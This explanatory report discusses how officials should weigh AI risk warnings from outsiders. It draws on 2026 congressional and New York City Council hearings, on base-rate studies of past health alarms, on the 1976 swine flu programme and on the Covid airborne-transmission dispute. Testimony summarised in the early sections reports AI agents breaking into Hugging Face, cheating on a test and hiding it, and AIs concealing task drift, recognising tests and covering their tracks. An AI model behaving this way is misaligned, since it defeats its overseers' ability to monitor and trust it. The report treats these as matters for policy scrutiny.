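# How governments should weigh AI risk warnings from outside the credentialed field

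## What counts as an outside warning, and what an official must decide

An outside warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that AI will or may cause harm, made by someone without recognised standing in AI research. Philosophers, forecasters, physicists, journalists, campaigners and people harmed by faulty systems have all issued such warnings. The harm can range from an algorithm stopping a benefit payment by mistake to human extinction. Some warnings have turned out right and others wrong, and an official who receives one has to decide how much, if anything, to do before knowing whether it is right. Outsiders who say there is nothing to worry about pose the same problem, because relying on a mistaken reassurance leaves a government as exposed as ignoring a correct warning.

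### The warnings of September and October 2026

American lawmakers faced this in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic after four months, posted on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

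Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action but disagreed on what to do. Solender (2026) collected their proposals in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Representative Ted Lieu was pushing a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee. Representative Nathaniel Moran asked for prudence, because "we need AI to flourish". The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. House Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying, with four sitting days left before the November election.

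On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. The listed speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which argues for more caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. No AI company had a speaker, as Stan noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). According to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything) and set up a federal agency for advanced AI.

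Public hearings followed, and on 30 September a Senate subcommittee heard five witnesses on "rogue" AI agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described how the agents had cheated on a test and then tried to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, said that capabilities were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos made the more modest claim that AI makes old attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but is not necessarily inventing new ones. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms whether or not anyone proves fault. The fifth witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI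 forecaster.

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, promised a bill to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, argued for a different Hawley bill that he co-sponsors, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Most of the other Republicans worried more about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day before, President Trump had met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

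On 5 October, all 51 members of the New York City Council sat for a hearing that ran past ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon testified that, on the current path, humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta could not say how big the risk was, as Gioino reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026). The Council was weighing a package of bills from its Speaker, Julie Menin, including a pilot scheme of incentives for AI whistleblowers. Objecting on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026) argued in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that the bills' definitions were broad enough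 to cover routine customer service software, and that the Council should check whether New York State's recent AI law had already made the bills unnecessary.

### Why "outside" is hard to define

A health inspector who receives a complaint about a surgeon can look up whether the person complaining is a doctor. An official can't do the same for AI, because nobody needs a licence to practise it and no board can strike anyone off. The nearest thing to a credential is probably a job at a leading laboratory, which Coxon gave up when he resigned. He presumably knew as much the day after he left as the day before. In the same week, Hubinger was saying much the same thing as a current employee. An official therefore can't judge much about whether a warning is true from whether it comes from inside or outside.

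An official must also decide what a credential qualifies someone to judge. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*. He is therefore well placed to tell the Council, as he did, that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. It is much less clear that this experience helps him estimate the odds of extinction, just as designing car engines teaches someone rather little about how many people will die on the roads next year. The same limit applies to experts who offer reassurance, because building a successful model or chip does not qualify anyone to say that the danger is small.

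An official also cannot simply defer to the top of the field, because its leaders disagree. As Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) summarizes their views, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns that AI could wipe out humanity, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls this nonsense. Both companies' sales depend on how governments treat AI. In this case, experts as well as amateurs are alarmed. Hinton, whose standing in the field is about as high as anyone's, was in the Senate briefing to talk about the dangers.

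### Who gives the warnings

It still helps to sort the people, because they tend to know different things.

Adjacent experts are trained in a related field that bears on part of the claim. Gaudette, one such expert, told senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system steered the attacker towards the network that runs the plant and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A security engineer can judge all of that account and say what would have stopped a better attack, but has no particular advantage in judging whether AI will one day start attacks on its own. Ohm is also an adjacent expert, but only on liability.

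Self-taught specialists have spent years on AI risk without the usual degrees or laboratory posts. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree and has written about the subject for more than two decades. These specialists often know the arguments better than many credentialed researchers. No institution has checked their work, so an official needs somebody to read it.

Journalists and campaigners mostly gather what other people know. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaigning group, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. Liu notes that the group wants a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, rather than money. Campaigners have an interest in alarming stories, but they are sometimes the only people with the time and lawyers to get documents released.

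People affected by a system usually know the facts of their own case better than others do, but they can rarely tell whether the error is isolated or widespread. In September 2026 the affected party was Hugging Face, but more often it is a tenant, a patient or a benefit claimant.

Former insiders have seen how a company behaves in private. Turner told the Council that he had sent Google DeepMind's then chief executive 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal, and that Google signed while two senior executives were still evaluating them. This is first-hand testimony that documents could confirm or refute. His estimate of a one-in-three chance of an AI takeover is a forecast, and his having worked at Google does not support it in the same way.

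Kokotajlo is hard to classify because he fits nearly every type. He studied philosophy as a graduate student before he joined OpenAI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he says that part of his job there was to forecast the future of AI, and that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He left in 2024, so his direct knowledge of the company was more than two years old when he testified. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and lobbies for particular policies. One official could reasonably classify him as an insider and another as a campaigner with a philosophy background, and they would give the same five minutes of testimony very different weight.

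I think most officials would find that they can resolve this by classifying each of his claims rather than classifying him. He is a witness to how OpenAI worked while he was there. His statement that METR got only six days on OpenAI's premises and could look into only one of several incidents is secondhand, but METR can confirm it. When he gives a probability, he is making a forecast, which officials can weigh by his track record. When he says what the government should do with the companies' computing power, he is proposing a policy as a citizen.

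### Mechanism, forecast and demand

Sorting sentences this way separates three things a warning may contain: a mechanism (how the harm would happen), a forecast of when it would happen and how likely it is, and a demand that somebody act. Kokotajlo's testimony contains all three.

The risk he describes starts with the companies' plan to automate AI research. If they succeed, the people in charge will depend on explanations that AIs write, much as a board of directors depends on its managers. He told the senators that current systems already drift from their assigned tasks now and then, and that some conceal it. He expects this to get harder to catch because AIs increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Researchers are also losing the ability to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning,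 and AIs are getting good enough at hacking to cover their tracks. A flaw could then pass from one generation of AIs to the next without anyone noticing.

He forecasts about a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. His spoken testimony gave no probability of catastrophe, though the 50% is easily misread as one. Coxon's "more likely than not" refers to losing control and Turner's one in three refers to a takeover, and Gioino reports no date for either. Because the three figures are for different events, an official who averaged them would not get a meaningful probability.

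He demands much more transparency, and that the companies move computing power away from AI research. He cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for this research, and suggests 10% as an example of a lower share.

Any of these can be right while the others are wrong. If the mechanism is sound but automation doesn't arrive until 2045, a sharp cut in research computing now would be a large sacrifice made very early. If the forecast is right and companies automate research in 2028, but new monitoring tools work well, the disaster never comes. The demand for transparency could be sensible even if both the mechanism and the forecast are wrong, because agents have already broken into other people's systems and outsiders could examine only part of what happened.

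Rejecting one part of a warning also doesn't refute the rest. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing American companies would help China, which is an objection to the demand but doesn't address the mechanism. Gallego disputed their objection, doubting that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. The anonymous Democrat dismissed Coxon because the forecast sounded extreme. That may be a fair reason to doubt the forecast, but it doesn't answer Coxon's account in Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

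### Counting the ways to be right and wrong

Suppose a ministry reviews 100 warnings of the same kind once it knows how they turned out. The numbers here are invented.

| | Hazard proved real | Hazard proved absent or trivial |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorities acted in time** | 12 | 24 |
| **Authorities did not act in time** | 8 | 56 |

A true warning is a warning of a hazard that later proves real, and the ministry received 20 (12 + 8). A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that later proves absent or trivial, and the ministry received 80. A missed warning is a true warning that the authorities did not act on in time, and there were 8. The base rate is the share of past warnings of the same kind that proved true, here 20 out of 100, or 20%.

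If the ministry had ignored all 100 warnings, it would have judged 80 correctly but been unprepared for all 20 hazards. The share of correct calls is therefore a poor measure of how well it did, and the losses from acting and from missing hazards must also be counted. Suppose that each action causes a loss of 1 unit, whether or not it was needed, that timely action prevents the harm, and that each missed hazard causes a loss of 4. The ministry's actual record then comes to a loss of 68 units (36 from its actions and 32 from its 8 misses), compared with 80 for ignoring every warning and 100 for acting on every one. If each missed hazard instead causes a loss of 10, with the warnings no more accurate than before, the total is 116 for the actual record and 200 for ignoring everything. Acting on everything still comes to 100, so it becomes the policy with the smallest loss.

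Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gave each of these 100 warnings a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated but no help in picking out the 20 that came true. A good forecaster needs to be well calibrated and able to tell which warnings are more likely to come true. Measuring calibration also takes many events, so nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinction.

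Real cases don't always fit the table. When authorities act and nothing bad happens, it can be hard to tell whether they prevented a harm or responded to a false alarm. Coxon's warning does not belong in either column yet.

### The order of the task

An official facing a new warning can start with the base rate, because it is cheap to find and gives a first estimate before anyone's eloquence or job title gets in the way. Next come the source and the argument: what this person was in a position to know, and whether the mechanism holds together. (People dispute how far a warner's general reliability should carry over to a single claim.)

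If the stakes justify more work, the official can test the warning. A red team, a group told to attack a plan, belief or system to find its faults, is suited to testing the mechanism. For the forecast, the official can use a forecasting tournament, in which people give probabilities for dated events and the organisers score the results. If no useful event will happen soon enough to score, the official can use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting numerical judgments from several people and combining them.

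The official must then choose a response, and the action the warning demands is only one option. The options form a graded response, a set of government actions ordered by cost and by how easily they can be undone. Near the bottom is a letter demanding information, like the one senators of both parties sent to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). A testing programme like the one Hawley and Blumenthal propose is higher up, and a ban on superintelligence is near the top. Finally, the official must record the warning's claim, the probability the office gave it and the action the office took, so that the next official has a base rate.

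## How often past alarms about health and technology were true

Researchers have reviewed past alarms at least twice to see whether they were justified. Allan Mazur, an American engineer and sociologist, judged a little over half of a set of post-war health alarms to be true. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said a government had overreacted, and agreed with the critics in four. Neither count includes AI, but both can help an official make a first estimate before looking at the details of a warning, provided the official knows what each one counted.

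### Mazur's 31 alarms

Mazur (2004), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, asked whether people could have told early on which warnings would prove true. He needed alarms old enough for the science to have matured, so he used Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), a collection of case studies of technologies that had alarmed people through the news. Lawless's team had identified more than 200 such episodes since the Second World War and chose 45 to study in detail. They meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rule in picking them.

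Mazur dropped the cases that posed no serious threat to human health, including a disease of corn and a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. That left 31 alarms from 1948 to 1971. They covered thalidomide, oral contraceptives, fluoride in drinking water, mercury in tuna, the disposal of nerve gas, injuries on synthetic turf and the X-ray machines that shoe shops used to measure feet.

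Mazur then judged each alarm true or false with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He read the scientific and government literature, interviewed experts, and generally accepted the position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, even when some scientists dissented. He reasoned that a determined searcher can find an expert to defend almost any of the 31 warnings. When the evidence was inconclusive, he followed the regulators. For example, nobody knew whether very low doses of X-rays do any harm, but regulators agreed almost unanimously that people should avoid needless exposure, so Mazur counted the early warnings as true. His count of true alarms therefore includes at least one unproven hazard.

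The result was 18 true and 13 false, or 58% true, as J.W. Anderson reported in a review of the book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur also looked for hallmarks, meaning features visible at the start that separated the true alarms from the false ones. The clearest was the source of the first news report. Alarms that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as alarms from government officials or citizen advocates. No group of alarms can be true more than 100% of the time, so those from officials and advocates must have been true less than half the time. (An official may notice that this puts other officials in the same group as the campaigners.)

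Two of Mazur's cases show why the source of a warning might matter. The scientists who warned about shoe-shop X-ray machines relied on widely accepted evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer, and they had no quarrel with shoe sellers. The early warnings about fluoride came from political activists in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison" in the water. Prominent opponents already distrusted big government and the aluminium industry, which produced fluoride compounds as waste.

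Alarms were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of coverage an alarm received made no difference. Alarms that journalists or sources had hyped were true about as often as the rest, though Mazur had expected them to be false more often.

### The 88 alleged overreactions

The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a suspected hazard before the proof is complete. Critics say this leads governments to regulate harmless things. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary regulation but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner then looked for examples themselves and published the results as *The precautionary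 principle and false alarms* in the agency's next volume, in 2013. They drew on an earlier paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

They searched the literature, interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books, including Mazur's. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If they found no recent international review, they used national reviews, and if they found none of those, they used articles in scientific journals.

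A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if it met two conditions. First, regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. A decision to do more research did not count as a measure. Second, later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. That phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67% to 95% confidence.

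| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard, and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critics considered one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
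| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk creates another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case meets both conditions | Swine flu, 1976 |

Critics who dismiss a warning can be wrong, as some were about acid rain. Two books had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests were unharmed, but that acid rain had damaged sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner therefore called it a real risk.

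In three of the four cases accepted as false alarms, regulators were wrong about food or farming. The United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the way it does so seems to be irrelevant to humans. Regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after a review found fewer surviving offspring among animals fed irradiated food. The Food and Drug Administration was then slow to approve other uses, even as evidence of safety built up. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to have farmers plant extra corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the crop. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

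In all four cases, regulators acted on evidence from scientists or government agencies. Four cases can't support much of a conclusion, but they fit the idea that governments rarely regulate on a campaigner's word alone. If so, a mistaken campaigner would have few chances to cause needless regulation.

### What the swine flu error cost

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one of them died after a forced march. They had caught a new strain of flu that resembled the virus of 1918–19, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Several beliefs about flu made this look like the start of a major epidemic. New strains tended to cause a few cases late in one season and an epidemic in the next. Epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, which made one due in about 1977, and the deadliest strains seemed to return after sixty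 or seventy years. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain.

On 24 March President Gerald Ford met the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole population. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said later. Congress approved $135 million with little debate. One member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the minutes record no real discussion of this. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four of them, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The scientists running the American programme reportedly knew this.

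The epidemic never came. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when the authorities suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid out $83 million, and legal and administrative expenses probably brought the cost of the lawsuits to about that of the federal programme. The total was therefore roughly $225 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 caused about 33,000 deaths and an economic loss of $3.9 billion, about 17 times that total.

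Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew in early 1976. Mazur likewise separates whether a warning was true from whether it was wise to heed it. But an official can accept that and still fault how Ford's advisers reached the decision. Storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection if officials could have distributed it quickly, and would have spared people the side effects if no epidemic came. The head of the disease-control agency doubted that officials could distribute it fast enough, a serious objection that the full committee should have discussed.

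Few people publicly doubted the programme, and some of them were outsiders. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader's Health Research Group said that everyone was being too alarmist, and hinted at a plot by officials and scientists to waste taxpayers' money. The group was right about the flu, but the supposed plot was no reason to expect a mild virus, and the six British volunteers were much better evidence.

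### Why the two counts don't conflict

Mazur judged 13 of 31 alarms false, or 42%. Hansen and Tickner accepted 4 false positives out of 88, or under 5%. The figures differ so much mainly because the researchers started with different kinds of case. Mazur took alarms from the news, while Hansen and Tickner took cases that somebody had already called false alarms and asked how many of those accusations were correct by their test. Their figure is therefore the share of accusations of overreaction that they accepted, not the chance that a warning is false or that a regulation is needless.

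Hansen and Tickner also left out false alarms that regulators had ignored, because nothing had been regulated, whereas Mazur counted them. When the evidence was unsettled, Hansen and Tickner left the case open, while Mazur classed all 31 alarms as true or false. In 1959, for example, Americans were alarmed by cranberries treated with a herbicide that might cause cancer. The review in Resources calls this a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner consider the question unsettled. They say the same of breast implants, although Mazur wrote that silicone implants do not cause degenerative disease.

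The two sets of cases overlap a little. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for seven of their 88 cases and accept none of the seven as a regulatory false positive. They excluded five because regulators hadn't acted, the evidence was unsettled, or there were other risks to consider. They judged the other two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, to be real risks. On those two, they do disagree with Mazur about the facts, if they have read Mazur correctly. One of the four cases they accepted, the corn blight, was among those Mazur had dropped from Lawless's list.

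### Is the test too strict?

Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive is so demanding that few cases will meet it, almost whatever governments do, because strong evidence that something is harmless is hard to get. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Under their rules, a government could restrict a harmless chemical for decades and the case would still count as unsettled.

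In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the "real risk" verdicts in the 2007 paper. He agreed that counting regulators' mistakes was an excellent idea, but said the paper called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. To be safe, regulators often assume the worst plausible exposure, and Cox objected that the paper treated such assumptions as measurements. He also objected that it treated some statistical associations between a substance and a disease as proof that the substance caused the disease. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could be labelled real under such criteria, which might explain why the paper found so few false positives.

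Hansen and Tickner have a reasonable case for their definition. They were testing the claim that precaution leads to needless regulation, and an alarm that regulators ignored can't be an example of that. They think it should take about as much evidence to declare a regulation needless as regulators usually want before they impose one, and they point out that a lack of evidence of harm is often only a lack of research. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they list all 88 verdicts so that others can re-sort them. They also give reasons to expect few false positives. Agencies have to justify their rules in cost-benefit analysis and defend them in court, and affected companies may accuse them of creating hysteria. Some companies have recruited scientists to dispute any hazard linked to their products, real or not, which would add to the unfounded complaints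 about overreaction.

The definition suits the question they asked, but their conclusion goes further. They say that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", or missed warnings. But the 88 cases include no count of missed warnings, and the agency's first volume covered only missed warnings. The 32 unsettled cases also make the number of false positives very uncertain. If a quarter of them turned out to be harmless things that governments had regulated, the number would triple, from 4 to 12.

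### Rachel Carson and the exceptions to Mazur's rule

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned that the insecticide DDT harmed many kinds of wildlife and could cause cancer in people. The warning lacked two of Mazur's hallmarks of a true alarm. It didn't come from a research scientist at an institution, and it wasn't isolated, because readers remembered the cranberry scare and the true alarm over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Carson had some scientific training, but Mazur describes her as writing as a journalist and a citizen. Her warning was still arguably the most important case in the political growth of the modern environmental movement. Critics included DDT on their lists of needless scares, but Hansen and Tickner judged it a real risk.

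An official who used Mazur's rule to filter out warnings would have dismissed Carson's, even though the rule allows for many true warnings from people like her. An official who used it as a starting point would have put the chance that she was right at somewhat under half, and then read her book. But Mazur's count gives every alarm the same weight, whether it concerns artificial turf or the most widely discussed insecticide in the world, so a rule can do well on the count and still fail in the case that matters most.

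Scientists at recognised institutions also raise false alarms. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Large studies later found no link, and ten of the researchers withdrew their support for the 1998 study's findings in 2004. Regulators went on recommending the vaccine, but many British parents stopped vaccinating their children for a time.

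### Why stories of ignored prophets can't give a base rate

Carson found a large audience, but many popular accounts of early warnings are about people who did not and were later proved right. One is *Warnings* by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, which, according to Garber (2017), concentrates on respected experts who foresaw disasters. The blog Bayesian Investor (2018) criticised the book because only small parts of it explain how to tell valuable warnings from those that should be ignored.

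Such collections can't supply a base rate, because they leave out the people who gave similar warnings and were wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each warn of a different disaster, ten are right, and hardly anyone remembers the other 990. A book about the ten would contain only correct warnings, even though the base rate was 1%.

The same gap makes it hard to learn how to recognize a good warner. Suppose that colleagues laughed at nine of the ten people in the book and at 891 of the 990 who were wrong. Ridicule was equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help identify who was right, but readers who see only the ten may conclude that it is a sign of a true warning. An official needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is not. Here it is 90% divided by 90%, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. A book about the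 ten can supply only the first of those percentages, so readers can't calculate the ratio from it.

Collections of supposed false alarms have the opposite fault, because the people who compile them choose alarms they already believe were false. Those beliefs can be wrong. Hansen and Tickner found that nearly a third of the alleged false alarms they checked were real risks.

Mazur's study largely avoids this problem, because Lawless chose the cases for another purpose and decades before Mazur judged them. But Lawless took only alarms that had made the news. A reviewer in *Choice*, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book, noted that nobody had made a comparable study of true warnings that went unheeded and unhyped. Many warnings reach officials in letters and emails that no journalist has seen. Mazur's figures don't cover these warnings, which may be true more or less often than those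 in the news.

### What starting odds an official can take

When a warning in the national news says that a particular product or practice is harming people's health, as in Mazur's cases, an official can reasonably start by giving it around a 50% chance of being true, or a little higher. If Mazur's 31 alarms had been a random sample, the share of such alarms that are true could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. They were not a random sample, so the uncertainty is wider than that.

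Governments can then adjust the estimate according to who raised the alarm. Suppose half of the 31 alarms had come from scientists and half from officials and advocates, and the scientists' alarms were true twice as often. About 77% of the scientists' alarms would then have been true, compared with about 39% of the others. Governments might therefore start by giving a campaigner's warning around a 40% chance of being true, which is still too high to ignore if the harm would be serious and checking takes little effort.

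These odds probably apply best to everyday harms from AI, such as a program that wrongly cuts off benefit payments. The system is already in use, the people affected can be found, and an auditor can compare its decisions with the rules. Even there, the comparison with a chemical like DDT is only rough, because a developer can change a program overnight.

Neither the 58% nor Hansen and Tickner's 5% is a useful guide to warnings that AI will escape human control or kill everyone, such as Jacob Coxon's forecast that humanity will probably lose control of AI. None of the alarms Mazur studied predicted human extinction. Most concerned a substance, a machine or a site that scientists could examine, and he waited decades before judging them. He also counted an alarm as true if the hazard was real, even if it was less severe than the warning claimed. That difference in severity matters a great deal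 when the warning is that everyone will die.

The hallmarks are also hard to apply to AI. Mazur's scientific sources worked at recognised research institutions and usually published after peer review. Coxon was a researcher, but he gave his warning in posts on X rather than in a normal scientific report. Many leading AI researchers work for companies that sell AI, so their reassurances deserve the caution that Mazur recommends for a manufacturer's assurances about its own product. The warnings of autumn 2026 also came close together, so Mazur's finding about isolated alarms would count against all of them equally and can't help an official choose among them. His finding about publicity is easier to use. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, so officials can expect questions from the public, but the size of his audience should not change their estimate of whether he is right.

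## Covid-19: outsiders who were right and outsiders who were wrong

Each of Mazur's 31 alarms concerned a different hazard, so the people who raised them are hard to compare. Comparison is easier for Covid-19 because many outsiders made claims about the same virus in 2020, some alarming and some reassuring, and events settled most of them within two years. "Outsiders" here are people without standing in epidemiology or hospital infection control, the fields governments mostly relied on.

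### The dispute over airborne spread

In February 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) released a video saying that the virus spread mainly in droplets too heavy to travel more than about a metre. On 28 March it tweeted "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation, according to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022). *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) explains that keeping apart and washing hands help against droplets, but that people also need ventilation, better masks and less time in crowded rooms if the virus also travels in aerosols, which are particles small enough to float.

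Lidia Morawska, an air-quality scientist at Queensland University of Technology, sent the WHO a petition from 36 experts on 1 April. WHO staff phoned her within an hour and two days later held a call with the whole group, which she found tense and defensive. On 16 April the WHO replied that airborne spread was "mainly limited to aerosol generating procedures", such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. The group then submitted a paper to journals, and two rejected it, according to *COVID-19 and Airborne Transmission* (Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, 2023). One reviewer reasoned that cases were falling in countries that had done nothing about spread over several metres, so it could hardly matter much. *Covid-19* (Dyer, 2020) reported that a third journal published the paper on 6 July, with the backing of 239 experts from 32 countries.

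Their argument was partly about droplet size. WHO briefings treated anything larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as a droplet that soon falls. But Morawska and Milton (2020), in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, noted that at normal indoor air speeds a 5-micron droplet drifts tens of metres before it reaches the floor. In still air, it takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. The falling speed of such small droplets rises roughly with the square of their diameter, so a 100-micron droplet falls the same distance in a few seconds. The boundary between droplets that soon fall and those that stay airborne is therefore near 100 microns, as the engineer William Wells had worked out decades earlier.

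The other mistake was officials' belief that droplets must carry the virus because people mostly caught it from someone nearby. Aerosols are also thickest close to the person breathing them out, just as smoke is thickest near a smoker. Jimenez and colleagues trace the mistake to Charles Chapin, an American health officer who in 1910 was trying to stop people from blaming disease on bad air.

By July 2020, researchers had found the virus's genetic material in airborne droplets smaller than 5 microns and had shown that the virus stays infectious in droplets of that size. This evidence made airborne spread likely but didn't show what share of infections it caused. Morawska's group asked the WHO to accept airborne spread as one of the main routes of infection, and later studies of outbreaks in badly ventilated rooms supported their view.

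The WHO changed its position slowly. On 7 July it acknowledged "evidence emerging" of airborne spread, but in a brief two days later it still held that nobody had demonstrated such spread from ordinary breathing and talking. It accepted in April 2021 that aerosols were important, and in December 2021 it stated on one of its web pages that the virus spreads through the air at both short and long range. Most of this history comes from people on Morawska's side of the argument, so the best evidence against the WHO is its own chief scientist's admission in November 2022 that "We should have done it much earlier".

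Only some of Morawska's group were outsiders. It included virologists and hospital doctors, and her laboratory was a WHO collaborating centre. But most members of the WHO's expert group on infection control were hospital clinicians, and aerosol scientists had little say. Many of the petitioners were what this report calls adjacent experts.

### The specialists who disagreed

Hospital specialists replied to Morawska in *Airborne Transmission of COVID-19* (Chagla, Hota and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that aerosols might spread the virus in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but argued that experience with patients showed it spread mainly through droplets and close contact. Infection beyond two metres seemed rare among more than 10,000 patients in Canadian hospitals and elsewhere. In one American case, 121 exposures of staff without high-grade masks led to only three infections. In Singapore,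 41 health workers were near a patient during procedures that produce aerosols, and none caught the virus, although only six wore high-grade masks.

These facts were relevant, but they couldn't support the conclusion. Both aerosols and droplets can infect people at short range. The low numbers were also weak evidence, because some infected people breathe out far more virus than others, so many patients infect nobody even when a disease is airborne. Specialists had misread the same pattern in measles, which most public health institutions still described as a droplet disease in 1985.

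### The January 2020 note

On 26 January 2020, with the outbreak still mostly in China, Yaneer Bar-Yam, Joseph Norman and Nassim Taleb, all from outside public health, called for early limits on movement. The Currency describes Bar-Yam as a physicist and Norman as a data scientist. Taleb wrote *The Black Swan*, a best-seller about rare events.

 Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, in *Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, also list Taleb's affiliation with an investment firm, Universa Investments.

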